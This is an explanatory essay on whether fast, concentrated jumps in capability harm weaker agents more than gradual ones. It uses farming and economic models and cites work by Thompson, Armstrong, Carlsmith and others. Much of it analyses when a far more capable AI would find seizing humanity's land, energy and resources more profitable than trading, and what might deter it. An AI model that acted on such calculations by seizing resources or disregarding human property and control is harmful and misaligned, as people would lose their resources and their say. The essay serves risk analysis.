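# Do Sudden Jumps in Capability Do More Harm Than Gradual Ones? The Argument from Efficiency Gaps Between Agents

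## What does the argument say?

In economics and the study of AI, an agent is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person, a firm, a state, or an AI system. Agents of similar ability usually do better by trading with one another than by robbing one another. According to the argument from efficiency gaps, when one agent becomes far more capable than the others, a sudden jump harms the others more than a gradual rise to the same level. The reasoning applies to any agents, but most people who write about it have AI in mind, because they disagree about whether AI will go from human-level ability to something far beyond it over decades or over days.

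Two neighbours, Ada and Ben, farm side by side. In a season, Ada can grow ten sacks of wheat or five bales of flax on an acre, while Ben can grow five sacks or ten bales. So Ada grows wheat, Ben grows flax, and they swap a sack for a bale. For each acre of Ben's flax, Ada gives ten sacks and gets ten bales. Growing those bales herself would take two acres, on which she could have grown twenty sacks of wheat, so the trade gains her ten sacks. Driving Ben off the acre and planting it with wheat would also gain her ten sacks, but she would have to fight for them, so she leaves his land alone.

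Ada becomes a thousand times more productive overnight. An acre now gives her 10,000 sacks of wheat or 5,000 bales of flax. She still gives up two sacks of wheat for each bale she grows, so trading for the flax from one of Ben's acres still gains her ten sacks. If she took that acre and farmed it herself, she would gain 10,000. If Ada cares nothing for Ben and always wants more wheat, her only reasons not to take his land are what she would lose in the attempt and the chance that it would fail.

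Suppose instead that Ada's output doubles every year. She reaches the same thousandfold advantage in about ten years. In the early years the acre is still not worth fighting over, and Ben can foresee her advantage. He can sell land while he is strong enough to refuse a bad price, form a league with other farmers, or help pay for a sheriff.

In this argument, "sharing" covers trade, gifts, and leaving others what one could take. The "efficiency gap" is the ratio between two agents' efficiencies at a given moment. A "jump" is a gain so fast that others cannot respond before it is complete.

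1. An agent that does not care about others shares with them only while sharing pays better than taking.
2. As the efficiency gap grows, taking gains on sharing.
3. A jump carries an agent past the switching point before others can respond.
4. Gradual improvement passes through intermediate stages, in which the leading agent still gains more from sharing and the others can build protections.
5. So jumps do more harm than gradual improvement.

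Step 1 applies ordinary economics to an agent without scruples. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that gives human welfare zero weight and needs zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it buys if it expects humans to punish a theft. According to an entry on LessWrong, a forum and wiki about rationality and AI, that draws on work by Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, kindness to humans serves such an AI's purposes only while humans are roughly its equals. But an agent may also hold back because it wants little. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. Similarly, if Ada wanted only twenty sacks, she would have little use for Ben's acre. The strength of step 1 therefore depends on what besides punishment could make a much stronger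 agent go on sharing.

Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is often offered as reassurance about step 2, but it only compares trading with staying apart. Under the law, both sides gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything, and some people have taken this as a reason to trust powerful AIs. After her change, Ada has an absolute advantage in both crops, because she needs less land than Ben to grow either. Ben still has a comparative advantage in flax, because he gives up half a sack of wheat for each bale and she gives up two. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the law assumes both traders have the option of living in peace without each other, and that it does not rule out one of them doing better still by killing the other and taking the goods. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the law also does not settle how the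 two sides divide the gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, adds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the weaker seller makes no sale at all if the buyer can get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere.

Arithmetic partly explains why, and at what odds, a more efficient agent would stop sharing. Stuart Armstrong works through one case, with hamburgers and cat videos, in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. Evidence on whether people and states behave as the arithmetic predicts has to come from experiments and history.

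Step 3 concerns response time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that the world may have to handle great challenges far faster than its institutions can manage, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. The step also assumes that the others are unprepared. If Ben hears in spring that Ada will be a thousand times stronger by autumn, he may burn down her barn in summer. Whether others would fight to prevent a jump they expect affects both this step and the total harm.

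The argument depends mostly on step 4. Ada still ends up a thousand times ahead on the gradual path, so the intermediate stages only delay the theft unless Ben gains something lasting from them. In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord list what humans might gain from a slow transition to advanced AI. Safety researchers would better understand what they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Alarm would spread through society and might increase the amount of safety work hundreds of times. Competitors would have time to catch up, so the balance of power would stay closer to what it is now. The multipliers are guesses, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it unclear whether a world of several rival powers is good overall.

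Some protections are available only early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise win. The agreement insures each country against losing. Once the winner is known, that country has no reason to sign. Provided that both sides can enforce the deal later, this is probably the clearest case of a protection that is available at an intermediate stage and that a sudden jump would remove.

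Step 4 could fail in two ways. Gradual improvement might not keep agents close to one another, in which case a slowly growing lead still becomes huge. Or the protections might wear away as gradually as the gap widens. Step 5 also depends on whether a gradual transition can do as much harm in ways that don't involve a switching point.

### Efficiency in gathering and efficiency in use

Ada got better at farming, which gives her a motive to take Ben's acre but not the means. Efficiency in *use* is how much an agent can make of what it wants from one unit of resources. Efficiency in *gathering* is how easily and reliably it can obtain resources, including those that others hold.

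Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, treats acquiring resources separately from using them more efficiently. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would have reason to acquire money and computing power through trade, or through theft or worse if that worked better. It would also have reason to improve its search algorithm to play better chess on the computers it already has. Only acquiring resources threatens anyone directly.

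An agent that is far ahead only in using resources can buy them on terms that benefit both sides. Ada could give Ben 1,000 sacks a season for an acre that earns him ten, and still keep 9,000. If the agent is far ahead only in gathering resources, it is a raider, like the Viking crews Thompson mentions, who did not need to farm better than the coastal villages they robbed. The argument is strongest when both gaps are wide, because better use makes the resources more valuable to the agent and better gathering makes them easier and less risky to take. General intelligence plausibly improves both, since planning and invention help with either. But better gathering also has an offsetting effect, because it can open up sources that nobody owns yet. Omohundro expects capable systems to look for new energy technologies and to explore space.

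### What "sudden" can mean

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates three ideas that people often conflate when they talk about AI leaping ahead. The transition from one level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one may be discontinuous, which means much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted. It may be fast in calendar time. Or it may be concentrated, leaving one actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else has. Carlsmith stresses that one can happen without the others. For example, progress can be very fast and still follow the earlier trend, with no one far in front.

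In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures a break from trend by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.) By that measure, the strength of chess programs jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007, without threatening anyone's property.

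Concentration depends on whether a lead lasts. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, contrast two views of an early lead in AGI. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as with earlier technologies. On the other, the leader uses the lead to entrench itself permanently.

The argument from efficiency gaps applies only to changes that are both fast and concentrated. If every farmer in the valley had become a thousand times better on the same night, no gap would have opened between them, and if Ada alone had pulled ahead over fifty years, the others would have seen the gap opening. A break from trend matters less directly, because it removes the warning. If everyone has expected a change for a decade, they have had a decade to prepare, even if the change itself takes only a week.

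Whether a change counts as "fast" also depends on how long the others need to respond. As Carlsmith remarks, people can decide quickly to recall a product. Negotiating a treaty and building the means to verify it usually takes much longer, so eighteen months may be plenty of time for some defences but far too little for others.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Writers on AI use *takeoff* to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and they define its speed in two ways.

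The older way to define takeoff speed is by elapsed time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* uses nearly the same ranges but calls them "hard" and "soft". According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow only if it lasts decades or centuries. A five-year takeoff is therefore slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Recent work often measures the time between milestones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and gives a figure of 18 months if developers go at full speed.

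The other way uses economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slow takeoff is more likely, taking the economist Robin Hanson's side in an older dispute with Yudkowsky. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which works out to a little under 3 percent growth a year. A four-year doubling means about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than anything in living memory. It counts as slow because it includes some years of an already transformed world before the fastest growth begins.

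The two definitions can conflict. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how steady technical progress can show up in output all at once if AI accounts for a tiny part of the economy until late on. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI sector starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at today's rate. The first one-year doubling of world output then begins after a little more than two years, and output has risen by only about a quarter over the preceding four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

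The opposite mismatch can also occur. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish the speed at which capability grows from the speed at which it spreads through the economy, and capability can grow rapidly in a laboratory while adoption outside it is slow. Clock time is therefore the better guide for the argument from efficiency gaps, because an agent could pass the switching point while world output had barely changed.

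*From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a series of transformative changes may be more likely than a single takeoff. The argument would then apply to each change separately, and the harm would depend on whether the other agents have time to recover between changes.

### What counts as harm

Ben can lose resources if Ada takes his land. He can lose influence even if he keeps all his land, because his share of the valley's harvest falls to almost nothing, and with it his say over the road, the river and the sheriff. He can suffer violence, whether or not Ada wins. He can also die, and if Ben stands for a whole species, his death means extinction.

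Carlsmith's argument about AI has similar grades. He asks first whether AI systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, then whether this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and then whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives each step its own probability, since none guarantees the next. He adds that it is not always good for humans to keep power. He wants to prevent AI systems that are out of human control from taking power away from people.

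The harm in step 5 is harm to those who fall behind, and it doesn't include lower output. Ben's acre yields Ada a thousand times more wheat after she steals it than it did before, so the theft would count as a gain in the valley's total harvest. Different kinds of harm can also move in opposite directions. A jump so complete that nobody resists might involve less fighting than ten years in which Ben has reason to strike early, but still leave him with nothing.

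## Why would a more efficient agent stop sharing?

### Hamburgers and cat videos

Armstrong's example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* has one resource, energy, and two goods, hamburgers and cat videos. A human needs 10,000 joules to make each. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is 2,000 times as efficient as the human at hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at videos.

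The human and the AI both still gain from trade. The human uses 10,000 joules to make a video and swaps it for two hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 joules to make. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20. Armstrong sets the exchange rate at two hamburgers per video, but any rate between one and four would leave both better off.

However, the AI could do much more with the human's energy than the human can. It could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules a human uses to make one. Buying the human's video saves the AI only 10 joules, enough to make half a video. Seizing the energy is therefore worth a thousand times as much to the AI as buying the video.

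Armstrong then supposes that the human can make a hundred videos a day and that the universe lasts for one day. He concludes that the AI would try to grab the energy even with "one chance in fifty thousand" of succeeding. The figure seems to come from the number of videos the AI could make with that energy. A hundred human videos take a million joules, enough for 50,000 AI videos, so one chance in fifty thousand is worth one AI video on average.

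Armstrong's figure seems to leave out the trade that the AI gives up by attacking. A hundred purchases a day save the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success times 50,000 exceeds 50, so the chance must be better than one in a thousand. The figure would be right if trade gained the AI only one video a day, but the human would have to raise the exchange rate to 3.96 hamburgers per video for that to happen.

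One in a thousand is still a very low bar, so the correction doesn't protect the human. Armstrong adds that the bar would drop further if the AI became more efficient or the universe lasted longer. He is right about efficiency. If the AI needed a tenth as much energy for both goods, seizing the energy the human uses to make one video would give it 5,000 videos. Buying the video would still save it half a video, so the bar would fall to one in ten thousand. A longer-lasting universe matters less than he suggests. If a failed attempt ends trade for good, extra days increase the gain from seizure and the loss from ended trade in the same proportion, so the bar doesn't change. It falls only if the human resumes trading after a failed attempt.

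More importantly, Armstrong's example omits any loss of the AI's own resources if its attack fails. Suppose the AI also owns a million joules, the same as the human, and would lose them all in a failed attack. If it trades, it gets 50,050 videos for certain: 50,000 from its own energy and 50 from the trade. If it attacks, it gets either 100,000 videos or none. To prefer attacking, it now needs a chance of success slightly better than one half, although its efficiency hasn't changed.

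### The break-even chance

The same reasoning gives a general rule, simplified here for illustration and not taken from the literature. The strong agent owns K units of resources and makes *s* units of what it wants from each. The weak agent owns R units and makes *w* from each. If they trade, the strong agent keeps everything it makes and gains the equivalent of a share *t* of the weak agent's output. If the strong agent instead tries to take the weak agent's resources and succeeds, it uses all K + R units at its own efficiency. If it fails, it loses its own K units and the gains from trade.

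- Sharing is worth Ks + tRw.
- A successful attempt is worth (K + R)s.
- A failed attempt is worth nothing.

The break-even chance is the probability of success above which trying to take pays better than sharing:

break-even chance = (Ks + tRw) / ((K + R)s)

Armstrong's example fits this rule if one unit is 10,000 joules. Then R is 100, *w* is 1, *t* is 0.5 and *s* is 500. The table keeps his values for the human and varies what the strong agent owns and how efficiently it uses resources.

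| Strong agent owns | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| K = 1 | 0.257 | 0.059 | 0.011 |
| K = 100 | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.5005 |
| K = 10,000 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.990 |

Efficiency in use matters most for an agent that owns almost nothing. With K at 1, the break-even chance falls from about 0.25 to about 0.011 as *s* rises from 2 to 500. For an agent that owns as much as its victim, the same rise lowers it from 0.625 to just over 0.5, and for one that owns a hundred times as much, it barely changes. The effect is smaller for agents that own more because greater efficiency lets them make more from the resources they already have and would put at risk, as well as from those they hope to seize.

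This is easier to see if the formula is split in two:

break-even chance = K/(K + R) + (R/(K + R)) × t × (w/s)

The first term is the strong agent's share of all the resources, and it does not depend on *s*. Efficiency in use affects only the second term, the value of trade. As *s* grows, trade becomes trivial, and the break-even chance falls towards the strong agent's existing share of resources, but no lower. If the two agents never traded, efficiency in use would make no difference.

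Suppose that Ada and Ben own a hundred acres each and that she can use all the flax he grows. Before her leap, she gains as much from trade as she would from his land, so even a theft that was certain to succeed would bring no extra profit, and her break-even chance is 1. After the leap makes her a thousand times more productive, her break-even chance falls to 0.5005. She has become better at farming but not at fighting, so her chance of driving him off is perhaps 0.5, which is very slightly too low for an attack to be worthwhile.

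A modest lead in gathering can start a fight that an enormous lead in use would not, because efficiency in gathering raises the chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two agents' efficiencies in gathering, so that an agent twice as good wins two times in three. With equal holdings and *s* at 2, taking becomes worthwhile once the strong agent is 1.67 times as good at gathering as the weak one. With *s* at 500, it only needs to be 1.002 times as good.

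The formula also assumes that the strong agent risks everything it owns, which a careful agent would avoid. If a failed attempt costs it only part of its wealth, that part replaces K in the formula. An agent that can act anonymously, or through proxies it doesn't mind losing, might own half the world and still belong in the row where K is 1. Efficiency in gathering can therefore lower the agent's stake as well as raise its odds. An AI that owns nothing, and expects to get nothing if it behaves, belongs near the top of the table however weak it is.

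Shulman makes the same comparison without the numbers. In his account, whether an AI attacks depends on how what it expects from cooperating compares with what it expects from winning and from losing. He infers that AI systems that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity are less dangerous than the analysis of very powerful ones suggests, because they are less likely to win and so have less reason to try. The table supports this for AIs with something to lose, but when K is 0 or 1 and *s* is 500, an uncertain chance of winning hardly deters an attack.

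### What the formula leaves out

Seized resources may not be fully usable. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes this point in explaining why rich countries don't invade poorer ones: most of a nation's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader needs time and effort to rebuild and co-opt. Armstrong adds that nations are averse to risk, rarely plan for the very long term, and would have trouble persuading their own elites and voters. Suppose the strong agent can use only a fifth of R after seizing it. With equal holdings and *s* at 2, even a certain victory would not be worthwhile, because it would bring the agent 40 units of output and cost it 50 units of trade. With *s* at 10, the same victory would bring it 200 units, and the attack would break even at a 0.875 chance of success.

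In the simple formula, a theft that is certain to succeed benefits the thief even between equals, so only the risk of failure deters the strong agent. When taking destroys part of what is taken, there is an intermediate range of efficiency in which the strong agent gains more from sharing than from even a certain theft. It can leave that range just by getting better at using resources. The width of the range depends on what the weak agent owns. Skills and goodwill are mostly lost when someone seizes their owner by force, but land and sunlight survive very well.

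Fighting also uses up resources that could have gone into production. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, models agents who divide their resources between producing and coercing. He finds that they can cooperate even if they meet only once, though one may still dominate the other. Other things being equal, an agent has less power the more its resources are worth in production, probably because a productive agent gives up more output for every unit it puts into weapons. If so, an agent that is good only at using resources may be more likely to be robbed than to rob.

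The formula treats every unit of output as equally valuable, however much the agent already has. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* defends a similar assumption for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that such an AI would care about many strange things and that at least some of its wants would be open-ended, so it would prefer having the whole universe to sharing it. If the value of output instead rises only with its square root, the break-even chance at *s* = 500 goes up from 0.50 to 0.71 with equal holdings, and from 0.011 to 0.10 with K at 1.

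Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove something close to step 1 in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, an agent moves resources among the regions of a universe and cares about how some of those regions end up. If the agent is indifferent to a region whose resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes something from that region. An agent that cares somewhat about the region will still interfere with it if the gains elsewhere outweigh the most it could lose there.

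Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the proof with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to get a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to change a bit elsewhere to the value it prefers. As long as enough bits elsewhere need changing, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about. They conclude that such agents trade only while trade brings in more than the agents could take by force or other means.

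In this model, though, the agent's actions have fixed results and nobody in the region resists, so it covers only cases where taking resources is sure to work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They don't estimate how powerful it would have to be before this stopped being true.

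### What comparative advantage assumes

The law of comparative advantage affects only one term in the formula, *t*, the share that trade brings the strong agent. If property is secure, trading takes few resources, and neither side can replace the other with something better, the law implies that *t* is above zero, but not that it is large.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe in *Economics of Conflict* that economists stress the gains from exchange and neglect settings where property rights are ill-defined or badly enforced, which is where conflict typically arises. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* applies the law of comparative advantage to such a setting, in which a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator should still divide the work between the two countries efficiently, so the law would still help to predict who makes the wine and who makes the cloth. But whether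 the Portuguese benefit would depend entirely on what the dictator wants, because they could no longer safely refuse his terms.

David Ricardo, who made the law of comparative advantage famous in 1817, knew that it also depends on resources staying where they are. In the chapter *On Foreign Trade*, he supposes that a quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, and that a quantity of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both, but if England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine, England saves the labour of 20 men and Portugal saves the labour of 10.

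Ricardo then says that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if the English capital and labour moved to Portugal and made the cloth there. On his figures, trade cuts the labour needed for England's cloth and wine from 220 men to 200, while making both in Portugal would cut it to 170. He thinks this won't happen, because people worry about capital they can't watch over and dislike leaving home for a strange government and new laws. He adds that he would be "sorry to see" these feelings weakened.

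So England keeps its cloth industry because the owners of its capital are reluctant to move it to where it would produce more. But in Armstrong's example, only force or law keeps the AI from taking the humans' energy. The AI stands to gain so much from taking it because the energy humans need to make one video would let the AI make 500.

Trading also takes time and energy. Armstrong's AI saves 10 joules on each video it buys, about what a small LED bulb uses in a second. Sending the request, waiting for the human, and checking the result all use up some of that saving. If the AI becomes a thousand times more efficient at everything, it saves only a hundredth of a joule per video, but the human takes just as long to reply. Ada's gain from trade shrinks in the same way. The ten sacks she gains from each acre of Ben's flax would have taken her an acre to grow before the leap, but take a thousandth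 of an acre afterwards. At some point, growing her own flax will take less effort than walking over to talk to him. She hasn't stolen anything at that point, but *t* has fallen to zero, so she has one less reason not to steal.

Weaker agents can also be the ones who stop trading. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models agents that choose between making things for themselves and adopting what others provide. When some agents are much more powerful than the rest, the weaker agents don't adopt the stronger agents' products in equilibrium, so they get no economic benefit from them.

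A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* disputes that a large gap in power prevents trade, using mosquitoes as an example. Humans would happily provide mosquitoes with stored blood if they agreed to stop biting, and both species would be better off. The deal is impossible because mosquitoes can't understand or keep an agreement, not because they are weak. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) also rejects the usual explanation that differences in strength prevent trade. The commenter adds that technology might make extermination cheaper, but it might make stored blood cheaper too. Anyone who expects extermination to become the better option has to explain why its cost would fall faster.

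In reply, another participant points out that an AI would have to kill humans only once to gain their energy and space more or less forever, whereas keeping them alive would use resources indefinitely. This seems a good answer for resources that outlast their owners, such as land and sunlight, but a weaker one where the valuable thing is people's skills. The commenter is also right that communication matters, and humans and AI systems can already talk to each other. If AI makes everything else easier, it will probably make negotiation easier too.

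### Replacing the weaker partner

The law also assumes that the partners stay the same. In Ricardo's example, nobody can turn England into a second Portugal. But an AI might be able to use the resources that keep a human alive to run another AI. It would then compare trading with the human to trading with something much better, or being that better thing itself. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will have a comparative advantage "only in theory" if AI can do everything people do and costs less to run than people cost to keep alive.

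The economist Noah Smith probably makes the best case on the other side in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose a gigaflop of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. It is better to use the gigaflop for engineering and have the human see the patient, even though the AI is the more productive doctor. Smith argues that more computing power doesn't change this, because a richer society demands more of everything, which raises the value of AI's best uses and so the cost of diverting it to lesser ones.

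His argument works only if AI is limited by something that people don't need. Computing power meets that condition because human brains don't need chips, but people and AI both need energy and land. If the energy and land that support the human doctor for an hour could run one more gigaflop instead, they would produce at least $1,000 of medicine rather than $200, and comparative advantage would not protect the doctor.

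Smith accepts this. He doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck, since the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years while energy prices have barely changed. But he also favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use. This is sensible, but it means people's livelihoods may depend on a law about data centres, while comparative advantage only decides which jobs they do.

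*Comparative advantage and AI* objects to a related demonstration that fixes the numbers at ten humans and ten AIs. Developers can run as many copies of an AI as they have chips for, and they keep building more chips. Smith would answer that the supply is still finite at any given moment. That is true, but his argument requires something other than the resources people live on to limit the supply. Whether something else will limit it depends on chip-making, and economic theory can't settle that.

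People might also remain hard to replace for a while because they can do things that AI can't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that human comparative advantage will narrow to two shrinking areas: physical work with measurable results, and work whose results are hard to measure. It says even these may not last, since AI systems that can simulate the physical world may learn to do without human intuition about it.

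Yudkowsky applies the replacement argument to sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence were collecting all of it, leaving Earth its share would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the loss is no reason for the superintelligence to accept it. To get the sunlight by trade, people would have to use it to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

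### The horse comparison

Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, mostly because internal combustion engines replaced them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and there was presumably always a wage at which employing them made sense. But that wage no longer covered a horse's feed, let alone the cost of raising a foal. Noahpinion puts less weight on feed, since calories were getting cheaper, and more on city land for stables and the human labor of looking after horses. On either account, a horse came to cost more than it earned, and its owner had better uses for the money.

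The comparison with horses holds for people who live by their labour. They need food, space and air, and the law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that their work will always earn enough to pay for these. As Yudkowsky puts it, the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour goes on existing. Horses were displaced without being robbed, and market prices could displace human workers in the same way, even if every contract were honoured.

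The case of horses is not a counterexample to the law of comparative advantage. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never traded with anyone. They were property and couldn't turn down a bad deal. The law would apply to people for as long as they keep the right to refuse, but the essay expresses doubt that they could keep it against a superintelligence.

Unlike horses, people can own property. A landowner whose labour has become worthless can still live on the rent, and someone with shares in an AI company may do very well. Someone who owns nothing and can't find paid work is closer to the position of the horse, though they can vote for a pension. But property also gives a stronger agent something to take. In the formula, a horse is a partner with R at zero, so there is nothing to gain by robbing it, while humanity's R includes most of the planet's usable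 land and energy. Owning these resources should protect people well while the law holds, but if it stopped holding, a superintelligence would try to take them.

The horses' decline was gradual, but that didn't help them. In the more than twenty years between the peak and the 1924 count, they couldn't buy land, learn another trade or lobby Parliament. People could do all of that, so the horses' fate is weak evidence of how much humans would gain from a slow transition.

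## What could make a much stronger agent go on sharing?

Property protects its owner only if stronger agents have some reason to respect it. Thompson (2026) looks for such reasons in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a revision of the 2025 paper about an AI that needs zinc, by removing humanity's defences one at a time and asking whether the AI would still stop short of taking everything.

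### Punishment and escape

In the mildest case, people can still punish theft by taking back the zinc and imposing a penalty, such as a fine or a cap on the AI's electricity or computing power. An AI that expects this buys the zinc instead. But people will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it.

If a theft costs people 10 and punishing it costs 15, they will let it pass, and the next one too, even though ten such thefts cost them 100. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft by AI, as societies tolerate some crime. People who expected the whole series would have reason to punish the first theft to deter the rest, but Thompson's game has only one round. As the AI gets better at gathering resources, punishing it probably costs more and hurts it less, so deterrence weakens as the gap widens.

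Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move between territories. An AI that steals everything gains a lot once and much less afterwards, because people move their productive capacity to a rival that steals less. A patient AI therefore "skims", taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

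People can carry their skills and some of their equipment to another territory, but not land, mines or sunlight, which a more efficient agent would especially want. The protection that comes from being able to leave also requires rival AIs that are about equally strong and don't collude. If a jump leaves one AI far ahead of all the others, people have nowhere to go. This defence therefore depends much more on how far the leading AI is ahead of other AIs than on how far it is ahead of humanity.

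### A stake in what the weak produce

In Thompson's third case, a single AI rules and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity, because poor subjects yield little. The AI can seize everything now and gain S, but people then have little reason to work, so it gets only *s* in each later year. Or it can collect a tax of T every year and leave people enough to give them a reason to keep producing.

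The choice depends on the AI's patience, δ, which is the value it puts today on one unit that it will receive next year. Patience lies between 0 and 1. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ). Seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI's patience must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67, for it to tax rather than seize. An AI with a patience of 0.9 values the taxes at 400 and the seizure at 190, so it taxes. An AI with a patience of 0.5 values them at 80 and 110, so it seizes.

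Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan. But it may still lose its position. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance each year that people or a rival will remove it, it can't value next year's tax at more than 60 percent of this year's, and it will seize everything. Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the short term, to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns against this, because such an AI would be a looter if it became powerful anyway. The warning is fair, although the proposals are meant to stop AIs from seeking that much power.

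The argument from efficiency gaps mostly concerns *s*, the yearly yield after a seizure. Thompson assumes *s* is small because people would still do the mining after a seizure but would have little reason to produce much. A much more efficient agent could run the mines itself. The table keeps *S* at 100 and *T* at 40.

| Yearly yield after seizure (*s*) | Patience needed to prefer taxing |
|---|---|
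| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.20 |

Once *s* reaches T, no AI is patient enough to go on sharing. Above that point, a more patient AI has even less reason to share, because it cares more about the future gains from running the mines itself. Ada is well past this point after her leap. The most she could collect in tax from Ben's acre is the ten bales he grows there, which would save her twenty sacks of wheat. If she farmed the acre herself, she would get 10,000 sacks every season.

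Thompson gives a reason for keeping *s* low only in a footnote. The AI's processing power might be better spent on interstellar engineering than on zinc, so it would leave the zinc to people, who give up less by producing it. This is the same as Noah Smith's argument about doctors, and it fails in the same way if the AI is short of land, energy or mines. According to the efficiency argument, a wide enough gap pushes *s* above T, but Thompson assumes from the start that *s* is below T. The model therefore describes how a strong agent would treat people if it needed them, but doesn't establish that it would.

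Even where the model holds, people might not like the result. Thompson accepts that the AI could enslave them. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output enough, and would avoid torture if it lowered output. But Thompson adds that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more. An AI might do the same by committing to a fixed tax or a cap on its share.

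The last case seems the worst, because the AI has only one chance to take what people have and no interest in their future. Thompson adapts it from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance, which it does if its patience over the wait for delivery is at least I/E, where E is what it gains from the trade and I is what it gains by ignoring people and looking elsewhere.

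If E is 50 and I is 30, the AI needs a patience of 0.6. I rises as the AI gets better at finding resources elsewhere. When I reaches 48, the AI needs a patience of 0.96, and when I reaches 50, it stops offering credit. In the model, it then leaves people alone with their subsistence. However, even if an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, it could still steal the mine.

Thompson concludes that an AI would engage in full-scale predation only if people can't punish it, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. But if the AI can use what it seizes better than the owners can, the first two conditions are enough. Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only through side effects such as pollution, and suggests that they could bribe it to stop. But it is hard to see what people could offer that such an AI would have much use for.

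### Being useful to a stronger agent

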